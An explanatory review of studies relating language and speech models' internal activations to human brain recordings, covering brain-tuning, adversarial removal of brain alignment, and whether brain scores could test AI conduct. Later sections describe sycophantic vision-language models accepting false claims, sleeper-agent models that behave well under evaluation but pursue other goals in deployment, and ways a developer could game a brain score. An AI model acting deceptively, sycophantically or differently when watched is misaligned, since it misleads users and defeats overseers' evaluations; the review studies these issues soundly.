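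The larger models may have failed to do better because their wider layers gave the regression too many predictors for the amount of data. A layer with 4,096 activations and four time delays has 16,384 predictors, and Oota and colleagues had only 3,737 scans for fitting. The models also received just 20 words of preceding text, so the test couldn't show any advantage larger models have in following a story over several minutes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier gave their models the full text and found that scores rose up to 14 billion parameters, although size didn't reliably predict scores above 3 billion.

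The statistics are also less certain than they appear. The paper reports nine participants, but its standard errors and p-values match a sample of six. In the angular gyrus, a region involved in combining meanings, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has an average score of 1.01, which is above the ceiling of 1. The ceiling there was probably set too low, although this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

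Oota and colleagues then compressed the models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B with AWQ reduced its size from 6.1 to 2.7 gigabytes and barely changed its score, from 0.924 to 0.933. A second method, SmoothQuant, gave 0.930. A third, GPTQ, tended to lower scores, for example from 0.929 to 0.870 for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Pruning half the weights in Qwen2.5-3B's linear layers gave 0.907. Pruning caused a large drop only in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.830 to 0.608.

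The researchers used FlashHolmes, a collection of nearly 200 probing datasets, to measure how compression affected the models' command of language. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether two expressions refer to the same person, from a model's activations. The researchers report that compression damaged information about discourse (the links between sentences), syntax and morphology (the forms of words), while brain scores stayed largely the same. This would be direct evidence that a model can lose linguistic ability while keeping its brain score.

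The paper's detailed results support this only weakly. AWQ and SmoothQuant preserved the brain score and left most of the listed probe results nearly unchanged. The large losses came with GPTQ, the method that also lowered the brain score. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, GPTQ cut one discourse result from 0.798 to 0.433 but the brain score only from 0.923 to 0.910. However, the three discourse results for GPTQ are identical to three decimal places in the Qwen and LLaMA models, which suggests a copying error. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the paper also reports that each compression method changed every participant's score by exactly the same amount, which is implausible for real recordings.

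The comparison by size is more useful. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.794 on the coreference probe, which tests whether a model keeps track of who or what a phrase refers to, while Qwen2.5-3B scored only 0.352. The larger model did worse on some other probes, but keeping track of references is central to following a story, and the larger model's brain score was still slightly lower.

### Instruction tuning

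Developers usually train a model further before releasing it as an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests and good responses. Many then add preference training, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people prefer. Both can make a model much more useful without changing its size.

López-Cardona and colleagues describe three studies with mixed results on whether instruction tuning raises brain scores. Khai Loong Aw and colleagues (2023) compared 25 models on two reading datasets and Blank2014, and found that instruction tuning raised scores by 6% on average. Lei and colleagues also found higher scores for tuned models, using recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Gao and colleagues used recordings of people reading and found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. They predicted brain activity from attention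 weights, which describe how strongly a model links each word to earlier ones, so their result may not apply to scores based on ordinary activations.

The largest effects come from Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, who scored 23 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used RSA, which involves no regression, on the Pereira2018 recordings of five people. These are the results for the original models and for versions with instruction and preference training:

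| Model | Last layer, original | Last layer, tuned | Middle layer, original | Middle layer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.221 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.266 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.234 | 0.269 | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.257 | 0.276 | 0.278 | 0.319 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.254 | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.271 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.278 | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.338 |

Tuning and greater size both raised the score. In the last layer, the tuned LLaMA2-13B outscored the original LLaMA2-70B. Scores also correlated with results on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They generally rose with ratings in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that similarity to the brain could be a new way to evaluate models.

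These results can't come from wider layers giving a regression more predictors, but they could have other causes, such as sentence length. The researchers compared the models with 1,000 randomly chosen voxels from each person, which can include voxels in visual areas. Long sentences take up more space on a screen than short ones, and they may also produce different activations in a model. If tuned models represent sentence length more strongly, their scores could rise for that reason alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared RSA with regression and recommend against using RSA on these datasets.

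The two groups also disagree about training. Ren and colleagues found that the score of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose gradually over 1.3 trillion training tokens, while the Pythia models' scores peaked within the first 8 billion tokens. The groups used different measures, layers and voxels, and nobody can tell from their results which of these differences explains the disagreement.

A model's score can change when its abilities do not, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of ability. Ren and colleagues put the words "Please complete the following text:" before each sentence, and scores generally rose. Five random words in the same place tended to lower scores slightly. The participants had seen none of these added words, and the model's weights were the same each time.

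Even a reliable effect of tuning could have several explanations. López-Cardona and colleagues connect it to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed for neural networks in general. It holds that networks that learn more tasks have fewer workable ways to represent the world, so they become more alike, and perhaps more like the brain. A simpler possibility is that tuning changes the range or scale of a model's activations in a way that raises its alignment score. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing instruction tuning with further training on the same amount of ordinary text, using spoken stories and controlling for word rate and position.

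### Why the recordings reveal little about reasoning

A model could become much better at mathematics without matching the language network any better, because people don't seem to use that network for mathematics. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of patients with damage limited to language areas who had lost much of their language but could still calculate, reason about causes and work out what other people believed. In healthy people, the language network responds little to arithmetic or music. Hard problems in logic and mathematics engage the multiple demand network, a separate set of regions active in many kinds of difficult task, and thinking about other people's beliefs engages the theory of mind network.

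Brain scores level off while functional competence improves partly because the scores come mostly from regions that handle language itself, and a model learns much of what those regions respond to early in training. A flat score in the language network is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped improving or that its reasoning has become less like a person's.

The next step is to score models on other brain regions, but the existing recordings are poorly suited to this. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the passages in datasets such as Pereira2018 don't reliably engage the regions used for reasoning. Responses there differ a lot from person to person, which leaves little for a model to predict. Most experiments on the multiple demand network compare blocks of hard problems with blocks of easy ones and produce a single value for each block type, but a brain score needs a separate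 response to each problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect scores in this network to follow functional competence more closely, but they leave testing this until suitable recordings are available.

Stories do engage some regions beyond the language network, where model size seems to matter more. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found the strongest effects of size in the left angular gyrus, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, which help people combine meanings and follow how parts of a story fit together. Oota and colleagues also found that scores depended most on size in the angular gyrus and nearby parts of the same wider system. A study that scores only the language network could therefore miss part of what larger models add. However, following a story is very different from proving a theorem or planning software.

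Oota and colleagues scored smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. A brain score uses only activations from reading the story, so an ability that depends on working through a problem in many written steps can affect the score only indirectly, through whatever the training changed about how the model reads.

The most capable models are also missing from these studies. Ren and colleagues could not score ChatGPT because its activations are not public, and every model listed in López-Cardona and colleagues' review has publicly available weights. The largest text model in the studies described here is OPT-175B, which dates from 2022 and is much less capable than many smaller models released since. The newest models, tested by Lin and colleagues, are versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. Most of the modern open models tested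 have at most 14 billion parameters, and a few have 70 billion. None of these studies covers a model released in 2026 or one that a company offers only through its own service, so they can't show whether scores stay level, fall or start rising again as models become far more capable.

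## What happens when a model is trained to match brains, or not to?

Comparisons between models mix the effects of size, design and training data. Researchers can learn more by changing one model and comparing it with a copy trained the same way except for the change being tested. If training on brain recordings improves a model at some task, and training on mismatched recordings doesn't, the brain data are the likely reason. This still wouldn't prove that a closer match to the brain caused the improvement, because training also changes other things in the network.

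Mariya Toneva argues for such experiments in an essay for The Transmitter. Toneva's group found that language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to sound. Longer written words usually contain more speech sounds, so a model might predict this activity just by representing word length. When the group located and disrupted the word-length information in a text model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva adds that the group caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand this area fairly well. In less familiar areas, researchers could easily mistake a similar coincidence for a real match.

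### How brain-tuning works

To compute an ordinary brain score, the analyst fits a regression that predicts brain activity from a model's activations, without changing the model. In brain-tuning, the model is also trained to reduce the prediction errors. Dan Schwartz, Toneva and Leila Wehbe brain-tuned BERT in 2019 using recordings of people reading a book chapter. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning* (2024), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva applied the idea to natural speech, using LeBel and colleagues' recordings of eight people listening to *Moth* stories.

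They tuned three speech models with about 90 million parameters each: HuBERT, the part of Whisper that encodes sound, and Wav2Vec 2.0, which learned to fill in missing audio as HuBERT did. They made a separate tuned model for each participant, as follows:

1. Pair each scan with the audio the person had just heard, allowing for the slow blood-oxygen response.
2. Average the model's output over that audio and pass it to a prediction head, a new linear layer that predicts the response of every voxel.
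3. Calculate the loss, which is the sum of the squared errors over all voxels: L = Σ (yᵥ − ŷᵥ)².
4. Adjust the weights of the head and the transformer layers to reduce the loss. The first stage of the model, which extracts features from the sound, stays fixed.
5. Repeat this over 24 stories until the loss on two other stories stops improving.
6. Fit a new ridge regression to the tuned model's activations and calculate its brain score on a story left out of the tuning.

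Later studies mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original table of weights, W, and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

In *BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), W is a 768-by-768 table, while B has only 4 columns and A has 4 rows. Training therefore adjusts 6,144 numbers per table instead of 589,824. With three tables in each of nine layers, that is about 166,000 numbers, in a network with 68 million. This produced scores about as high as updating every weight did, and the scores were more stable during training.

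Extra training alone might also change a model. To test this, Moussa and colleagues trained control models on the same audio paired with the wrong scans, which they made by shuffling the scans in blocks. These models had much lower brain scores than the originals. Another control, trained further on the story audio alone, performed about as well as the original model on other tasks. The benefits of brain-tuning therefore depend on pairing the audio with the right brain responses.

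### New stories and new people

The gains would mean little if they applied only to the recordings used for tuning. Moussa and colleagues tested each model on the same person's recordings from a new story, and Vattikonda and colleagues also tested each model on other people. Moussa and Toneva (*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, 2025) tuned a single model on three people, after projecting their scans onto a common map of the cortex. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (*Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, 2026) tuned models on fMRI and tested them on ECoG, a different recording method.

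| Study | Tuned on | Tested on | Result compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moussa and colleagues | fMRI, one person per model | Same person, new story | Score about 30% higher in late language regions for two of three models |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | fMRI, one person per model | Same person, new story | Score 12.5% higher across the cortex |
| Vattikonda and colleagues | fMRI, one person per model | Different person, new story | Score at least 7% higher |
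| Moussa and Toneva, 2025 | fMRI, three people together | Same people, new story | Score up to 50% higher in language regions |
| Vaidya and colleagues | fMRI, one person per model | ECoG, nine patients, a podcast | Prediction error about 1% lower |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies averaged over different brain regions and model layers. But all four studies found improvement on new stories, and three also found it in new people. The 2025 model by Moussa and Toneva needed only about a fifth of the usual data from a new person to match the original model's best score. It also improved predictions for 16 people from the Narratives collection who heard a 56-minute story, and did nearly as well as a model tuned on those 16 people.

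The gains were uneven across the brain. Tuning BrainWavLM on the whole cortex raised scores in the auditory cortex by only 4% on average, and scores fell in some early auditory areas. The auditory cortex contains at most 2,700 of more than 80,000 voxels, so the rest of the cortex has far more influence on the training. Tuning on the auditory cortex alone raised scores there by 5.5% and by 11% elsewhere.

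The ECoG result is surprising because fMRI is much slower than ECoG. Vaidya and colleagues tuned WavLM on fMRI, froze it, and fitted new regressions to the podcast recordings. A scan every two seconds can't capture changes faster than 0.25 cycles per second, yet tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by 0.60% for these faster changes, compared with 1.16% for slower ones. Tuning on half the scans worked equally well, because most of the usable fMRI signal is even slower. Each doubling of the number of stories tended to add about the same amount to the ECoG score.

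These effects were small but consistent across electrodes. Vaidya and colleagues compared the tuned models only with the original WavLM and with models tuned on fewer or slower scans. They didn't include models tuned on mismatched scans or on a text model's activations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement required brain data.

Moussa and Toneva (2026) ran the largest test on new people with *RABBiT*, a model that predicts fMRI directly from audio. They trained it on six people watching the television series *Friends* and tested it on 324 people listening to stories from Narratives or to *The Little Prince*. Without any recordings from these listeners, it predicted their average response in language regions better than a comparison based on other listeners did. When they left out the brain-tuning, performance fell to about 60%. But a group average is an easier target than one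 person's recording because it contains less noise and fewer individual differences. Adding the *Moth* recordings to the training brought no consistent benefit, which suggests that more brain data won't automatically help.

Success with new people doesn't rule out simple explanations, because a model that learned to represent speech rate more clearly would also do better on them. Moussa and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this by removing from the activations whatever they could predict from the sound's frequencies, from pairs and triples of phonemes, and from how the mouth forms each phoneme. In late language regions, this lowered the scores of brain-tuned models by a smaller percentage than those of the original models, so the tuned models' scores there depended less on speech sounds. The test doesn't control for position in the story.

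### Do brain-tuned models understand speech better?

Moussa and colleagues also tested their models on six ordinary speech tasks. Brain-tuning made the models better at recognising speech, phonemes and single words, matching a spoken request to one of 46 actions, and telling apart three types of sentence. It made one model slightly better at recognising emotions and the other two slightly worse.

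The researchers conclude that training on brain recordings improves the models' understanding of meaning. There is good evidence that the models perform better, but it is less clear that they understand more. Two of the tasks with the largest gains were identifying phonemes and classifying sentence types. The sentence types come from a collection designed for phonetics. Some sentences bring out dialect differences, others pack in many combinations of sounds, and the rest are varied. A model could tell these types apart without knowing what the sentences mean. The researchers count both tasks as semantic because training on a text model's activations also helps with them, but those activations encode which words occur as well as what the words mean.

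Comparisons with text models also test whether brain data add anything special. Moussa and colleagues trained a copy of Wav2Vec 2.0 to predict the activations of Llama 2, a text model, instead of brain responses. This copy did slightly better than the brain-tuned one on phonemes and sentence types. In 2025, the model tuned on brain data from three people matched but did not beat a Llama-tuned one on the same two tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues found that tuning on brain data and tuning on LLaMA improved information about word meaning by about the same amount in the layer they used to predict the brain. Tuning on LLaMA also raised the brain-prediction score by 11.1%, nearly as much as the 12.5% from tuning on brain recordings.

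Brain-tuning also helped larger speech models less. This would make sense if brain recordings mainly supply information about words and their meanings that small speech models lack. Larger models may already have more of this information, and a text model can supply it without hours of brain scanning. The improvements are still real, but there is less reason to think they come from processing speech more as a person does.

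### Training a model to match the brain badly

If brain alignment helps a model use language, removing it should make the model worse at using language. Merlin and Toneva tested this in the study they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used three text models (BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B) and two sets of fMRI recordings of people reading. In one set, eight people read a *Harry Potter* chapter at two words a second. The other set is the reading half of Deniz and colleagues' *Moth* recordings.

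They gave each model two heads, one to predict words and one to predict voxels in language regions. The total loss is

L = 0.1 × L_words + 10 × L_brain

L_words is the usual loss for word prediction, and L_brain is based on the correlation between predicted and recorded responses:

L_brain = −(1/V) × Σ rᵥ²

V is the number of voxels and rᵥ is the correlation for voxel v. Better brain predictions make L_brain more negative, so normal training would improve them. Merlin and Toneva placed a gradient reversal layer between the model and the brain head. This layer passes activations to the head unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient returning to the model. The head therefore learns to predict the brain as well as it can, while the model learns to give it as little useful information as possible. The word head has no such layer, so the model still learns to predict words.

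Squaring the correlation means the model does best when the correlation is zero. Without the square, the model could reach a correlation of −1, the lowest possible, by producing predictions that are exactly upside down. A new regression could then flip them and predict the brain perfectly.

This procedure could damage a model regardless of what it removes, so Merlin and Toneva made a control version, called the brain-preserving model. They trained it with the same text, losses and reversal layer, but shuffled the order of the scans so that they no longer matched the words. They compared the two versions only if word prediction on new text did not differ significantly and the first version's brain score was significantly lower.

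They then tested both on more than 200 FlashHolmes probing datasets in five areas: syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. One probe, for example, must distinguish "the cucumber was hurled" from "the cucumber were hurled" using only the model's activations. A version won a dataset if it did significantly better than the other over six runs.

Across all models and recordings, the brain-preserving versions won significantly more often. The individual results varied:

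| Model | *Harry Potter* recordings | *Moth* recordings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Significantly more wins for the brain-preserving version | Significantly more wins for the brain-preserving version |
| GPT-2 small | More wins for the brain-preserving version, but not significant (p = 0.055) | No consistent difference |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Significantly more wins for the brain-preserving version | Significantly more wins for the brain-preserving version |

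BERT with the *Harry Potter* recordings was the only combination with a significant difference in all five areas of language. When the researchers averaged over all six combinations, no single area had a significant difference. They also brain-tuned each model to match the recordings, and the tuned versions beat the brain-preserving ones every time. Only the brain-preserving versions were trained with a reversal layer, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The tuned versions won significantly more often than the original models in four of the six combinations.

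### Is brain alignment necessary for competence?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for maintaining linguistic competence, which goes further than their evidence supports. Their experiment is still the most direct test so far, and the shuffled scans rule out the simplest explanation, that any training of this kind does the same harm.

The main problem is that the information that predicts brain responses is also information about language. Brain responses during reading depend on which words people see and what they mean, so training that makes everything useful for predicting those responses harder to extract from a model will probably do the same to some of this information. Probes for grammar and meaning then do worse, even if the match with the brain contributed nothing itself. Training a model so that word frequency is harder to extract might well harm the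 same probes, but that wouldn't show that competence requires alignment with word-frequency tables.

The shuffled scans can't show whether brain-predictive information is especially important. They contain nothing that the model could learn to hide, so the control version loses very little information of any kind. A better control would remove an equal amount of other information, such as features taken from another language model. If hiding brain-predictive information did more harm than this control, there would be reason to think that the brain data identify something especially important.

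The experiment also provides evidence against a strong reading of "necessary". The altered models predicted words about as well as the control models, although their brain scores were much lower. They therefore seem to have kept the ability they were originally trained for, though a small difference could have gone undetected. Probes, like brain scores, measure whether information is easy to read from the activations. They don't show whether the model could still use that information when producing text.

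Comparing only the participants whose recordings produced a clear drop makes sense for studying what a drop does. However, runs that damaged the model more may have been more likely to qualify. It would be more informative to include everyone and test whether larger drops in brain score go with larger losses on the probes. The GPT-2 results fit such a pattern. On the *Moth* recordings, the score fell significantly for only three participants, and the probes showed no consistent effect. (The paper says that the *Moth* recordings come from six people but reports a significant drop for eight with Llama, so its participant counts need checking.)

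Counting wins also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a model could lose on many datasets by a fraction of a percentage point each time. The largest model has only about 1 billion parameters. Larger models may store the same information in more places, which could make it harder to remove or make its removal less harmful. All the recordings come from people reading one word at a time, and nobody has yet tried this experiment with natural speech.

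### Signals from reasoning regions

Kean and colleagues (2026) confirmed that logical reasoning depends on a brain system separate from the language regions, so those regions may be the wrong place to look for signals that improve reasoning. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) therefore used fMRI recordings of people solving deductive problems, in which a conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't, in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*.

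Language models' activations predicted a substantial share of the explainable variance in reasoning regions when the researchers combined all types of problem, but the predictions were worse within a single type. Part of the overall match may therefore come from telling the types apart, which a model could do from their wording without reasoning about the problems as people do.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for directions in the model's activations that reflect the joint structure of those activations and the brain responses. They pushed the activations along these directions while the model was answering, and used the directions in further training. They tested ten models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, far larger than those in the brain-tuning experiments above. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, and the benefit carried over to other types of reasoning and added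 to the gains from training on text alone.

This is the best evidence here that brain signals can improve a model's answers, rather than what a probe can read from its activations. But 13 points is the largest gain, so the usual gain is smaller, and deductive problems are a narrow part of reasoning. A useful direction also doesn't have to reflect how the brain reasons. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (Andric, 2025) steered a model along directions derived from MEG recordings, and the robust direction was linked to how common words are.

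### How closely do scores and abilities move together?

Several of these experiments show that a model's brain score can change without a matching change in its abilities. Moussa and colleagues trained some of their speech models to predict the activations of a larger version of Whisper. These models matched or beat the originals on ordinary tasks, but their brain scores fell in late language regions. Merlin and Toneva's altered models lost brain alignment but kept their ability to predict words.

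Training a model on a task can also change its brain-alignment score. Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, trained four models on summaries of books. All four then matched the brain better, although three were no better at predicting words, so a brain score can rise without better word prediction. The researchers attribute the rise to a deeper understanding of the text, but it could also come from other effects of the training, such as practice with long passages.

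Together, the experiments support a modest causal link between brain alignment and performance on language tasks. Some information about words and their meanings helps a model predict brain activity and do language tasks, so adding or removing it often changes both. The link is too weak to infer a particular ability from a change in the alignment score, and a higher score after training does not show that a model has acquired the mental process that people use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns against the second inference in the case of Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments. A model without that training could approximate the same fMRI pattern, which suggests that such matches are easier to obtain than many people assume.

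These experiments also did not test how a model treats its users, including whether changing its brain score makes it more honest or less willing to help with something harmful. Merlin and Toneva mention a proposal that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy, but they tested linguistic competence. The speech studies tested recognition and classification, and Xiao and colleagues measured only whether answers to reasoning problems were correct.

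## Could the score serve as a test of conduct that developers cannot train against?

A brain score would be a useful safety test if it predicted how a model treats people and if developers could not raise it without improving that conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that evaluators want evidence beyond a model's answers and visible reasoning because several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Nobody has yet shown that brain scores predict the conduct of language models, and developers have several ways to raise the scores.

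### The hope that brain-like models are safer

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean and cooperate, and these abilities depend partly on how the brain is built and how it learns. If engineers understood how the brain produces these abilities, they might be able to give AI systems similar ones.

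The roadmap evaluates several ways to do this, from simulating whole brains in detail to working out what the brain's learning goals are. The proposal closest to brain scores is to train AI systems further on brain data. Mineault and colleagues connect it with two safety problems: robustness (responding safely to unexpected inputs) and specification (getting a system to do what people mean and not just what they literally ask for).

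These are reasons to build AI in a certain way. Using a brain score to judge a finished model is a different idea, and it needs evidence that models with higher scores behave better.

### Evidence linking brain scores to conduct

No published study appears to have tested whether language models with higher brain scores are more honest or less willing to help with harmful requests. The closest study, *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), uses pictures instead of speech. It tested 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

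The study calculated brain scores by using activations from each model's vision encoder, the part that processes the image, to predict fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. It measured sycophancy by giving each model 6,400 false claims about photographs, for example that a clearly visible object wasn't there. If the model disagreed, a second message put more pressure on it.

The models accepted between 3.7% and 99.5% of the false claims. This had no significant correlation with the overall brain score (−0.255, p = 0.424). These are six of the 12 models:

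| Model | Type of vision encoder | Overall brain score | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-500M | SigLIP | 0.393 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen-ViT | 0.405 | 8.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | CLIP-ViT | 0.403 | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | CLIP-ViT | 0.408 | 60.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen-ViT | 0.416 | 73.1% |
| LFM-2-VL-8B | SigLIP2-NaFlex | 0.403 | 96.5% |

Phi-3.5-Vision and LFM-2-VL-8B have the same brain score, but one accepted about a quarter of the false claims and the other nearly all of them. Qwen2-VL-2B has the highest brain score of all 12 models and accepted almost three-quarters of them.

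Shah and colleagues instead emphasise that higher brain scores in the early visual cortex, which processes simple features such as edges, went with less sycophancy (a correlation of −0.441). They suggest that a model that represents an image faithfully has a firmer basis for rejecting false claims about it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. One method gave a confidence interval that excludes zero, but a one-sided permutation test gave p = 0.071. The result also depends heavily on PaliGemma2-10B, which had the lowest early visual score and accepted the most false claims. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about −0.32.

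The strongest correlation, −0.597, was between alignment scores in early visual regions and how often models accepted claims that a visible object was missing. Its p-value was 0.040, but it was one of 30 correlations, one for each combination of brain region and type of claim. Correcting for 30 tests would require a p-value below 0.0017.

The sycophancy test is also flawed because every claim in it was false. A model that always disagreed would look perfectly resistant without using the image. SmolVLM-500M accepted 0.0% of the claims before the second message, and three other models each accepted 80.7%, so some models may have followed a fixed pattern of answers. Adding an equal number of true claims would reveal this.

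Even if the early visual correlation is real, it is too weak to use for judging a single model. Among these 12 models, a score one standard deviation above average would predict about 16 percentage points less sycophancy, but that prediction would typically be off by more than 30 points.

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, studied something closer to conduct in text models. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models on fMRI recordings, on the ETHICS benchmark of moral judgement, or on both. The recordings came from people who read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each one.

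The training did not significantly raise the models' brain scores. DeBERTa, for example, scored 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both the recordings and the ETHICS benchmark. Models trained on both also did not consistently do better on ETHICS than models trained on ETHICS alone. Because the brain scores hardly changed, the experiment can't show what would happen if they rose. ETHICS also tests only whether a model recognises wrongdoing, and a model that recognises fraud could still help someone commit it.

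The evidence about robustness is somewhat better, though it also comes from vision. Karpov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Joel Dapello and colleagues trained vision models on brain recordings from macaques. The models became more resistant to adversarial images, which attackers alter to cause mistakes. Shah and colleagues cite a comparison of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues, in which more human-like models tended to resist such attacks better, although this depended on how the researchers measured similarity to humans. Resisting these attacks makes a model more reliable, but not necessarily more honest.

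### Same score, different conduct

Suppose a developer makes two copies of a language model with 48 layers. Layers 1 to 20 are identical in both. The developer then trains only the later layers, teaching one copy to refuse requests for help with fraud and the other to accept them. For any text x, the two copies work as follows:

activations at layer 20: h = f(x)

output of the first copy: g₁(h)

output of the second copy: g₂(h)

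The function f stands for the shared layers, and g₁ and g₂ stand for the different later layers. An analyst who scores layer 20 uses only h, which is the same for both copies, so the regression, its predictions and the brain score will be identical whatever the later layers do. Layer 20 is a realistic choice because it is about 42% of the way through the model, and Cheng and colleagues found the best-scoring layers between 40% and 70%.

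Shah and colleagues' experiment has a similar gap. They scored only the vision encoder, but a separate language component produces the answers. Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-v1.6-7B use the same type of encoder and have similar brain scores, but LLaVA accepted more than twice as many false claims.

Scoring every layer would reveal some differences of this kind, but it could miss a model that behaves badly only in certain situations. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation and pursue other goals in deployment. If a story never contains the cue that triggers the bad behaviour, a safe and an unsafe model could have almost identical activations at every layer.

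A similar problem arises within a single layer. Paris and Finn found that 1–3% as many directions as a layer has dimensions were enough for the full score. In a layer with 1,600 dimensions, that could be 32 directions. Let X be the table of activations and A a table that converts each row of X into 32 numbers. The predictions are

ŷ = XAb

where b contains the 32 regression weights for one voxel. Now change the activations by adding a table C for which CA = 0. The predictions stay the same, because

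(X + C)A = XA

The rows of C can vary in 1,568 independent ways (1,600 − 32) without affecting the score. If the analyst fits a new regression to all 1,600 dimensions, the score may change a little, because C could add noise or useful information. The score therefore barely constrains the other 1,568 dimensions.

The 32 directions could contain information that matters for conduct, such as the topic of a conversation, so we can't conclude that 98% of the model's behaviour is unrelated to the score. But a single direction outside them would be enough to represent whether the user seems easy to deceive, and later layers could use it to influence the model's output.

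### What story listening leaves out

People listening to a story in a scanner don't have to decide whether to admit a mistake, refuse an order or deceive someone for money. Their brain recordings can show how they respond to hearing about a lie, which is very different from deciding whether to tell one.

Dangerous requests and conflicts of interest are also rare in such stories, so a brain score tests the model mostly in situations where safe and unsafe models are unlikely to differ. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch et al., 2025) suggests extending brain prediction beyond passive viewing and listening, for example to recordings of people playing video games, which would at least involve goals and decisions. A test of honesty would need recordings of people who can gain something by lying, including both those who lie and those who don't.

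Even then, a close match to a human brain would not guarantee good conduct, because people deceive too. Mineault and colleagues note that humans also wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and that high intelligence doesn't make someone ethical. They therefore recommend copying selected human properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and avoiding the harmful ones.

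An ordinary brain score rises when a model predicts any response in the chosen brain regions, whether that response helps the listener understand a speaker's intentions or reflects a prejudice against the speaker. An honest person and a habitual liar may also respond similarly to the same story, and the public story recordings don't identify which participants are honest.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that when people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. For example, if a school judges teachers only by exam results, teachers may drill likely questions and raise scores even if pupils understand no more than before.

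Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues apply this law to brain prediction in the opinion paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*. They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, so they adopted prediction of neural activity as a substitute and selected models that did well on it. They describe a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit they were supposed to explain. In their view, researchers taking this approach have mostly rediscovered which kinds of activations suit a linear regression.

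Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about understanding the brain, but it is stronger for conduct, because the recordings measure brain activity and not conduct. A company could raise a brain score in three ways, and a safeguard against one may not work against the others.

### Choosing favourable layers and settings

A company can raise a score without changing the model by trying different settings and reporting the best result. It might test 48 layers, four lengths of preceding text and three ways of combining tokens, giving 576 scores. If all of them had the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest would on average be about 3.1 standard errors above that value. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the actual gain would be smaller.

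Testing the chosen setting on separate recordings removes this gain from luck. But a setting can still raise the score for reasons unrelated to language, such as by making sentence length easier to extract. Evaluators can reduce both problems by fixing the settings before they see the model.

The results of Jia's L-PACT tests depend heavily on the rule for success. None of the 414 comparisons passed, but 196 would have passed if Jia had required only an improvement over simple features. So few of the raw scores were positive that, in most of those 196 comparisons, the model would have predicted the recordings badly but still beaten a baseline that did even worse.

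### Training on public recordings

Developers can also train a model to predict the public recordings better, as brain-tuning does. Merlin and Toneva used gradient reversal to lower scores while keeping word prediction about the same. Developers can therefore adjust a brain score in either direction while preserving a model's main ability.

A dishonest developer could even raise the score without changing the model's output. The developer could add 32 units to one layer, train them to predict brain activity, and prevent the rest of the model from using them. The regression would gain 32 useful predictors, but the model would be just as likely to lie or help criminals as before.

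Testing on hidden recordings would not necessarily reveal this trick. Brain-tuned models also predict responses to new stories and in new people, so the extra units could too. Withholding data keeps a model from memorising the test, but developers could still teach it the general skill of predicting brain responses, which is unrelated to conduct.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, studied what happens when the score is the only goal. They started with tables of random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to increase their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. They used data from five experiments and several similarity measures, including linear regression and CKA.

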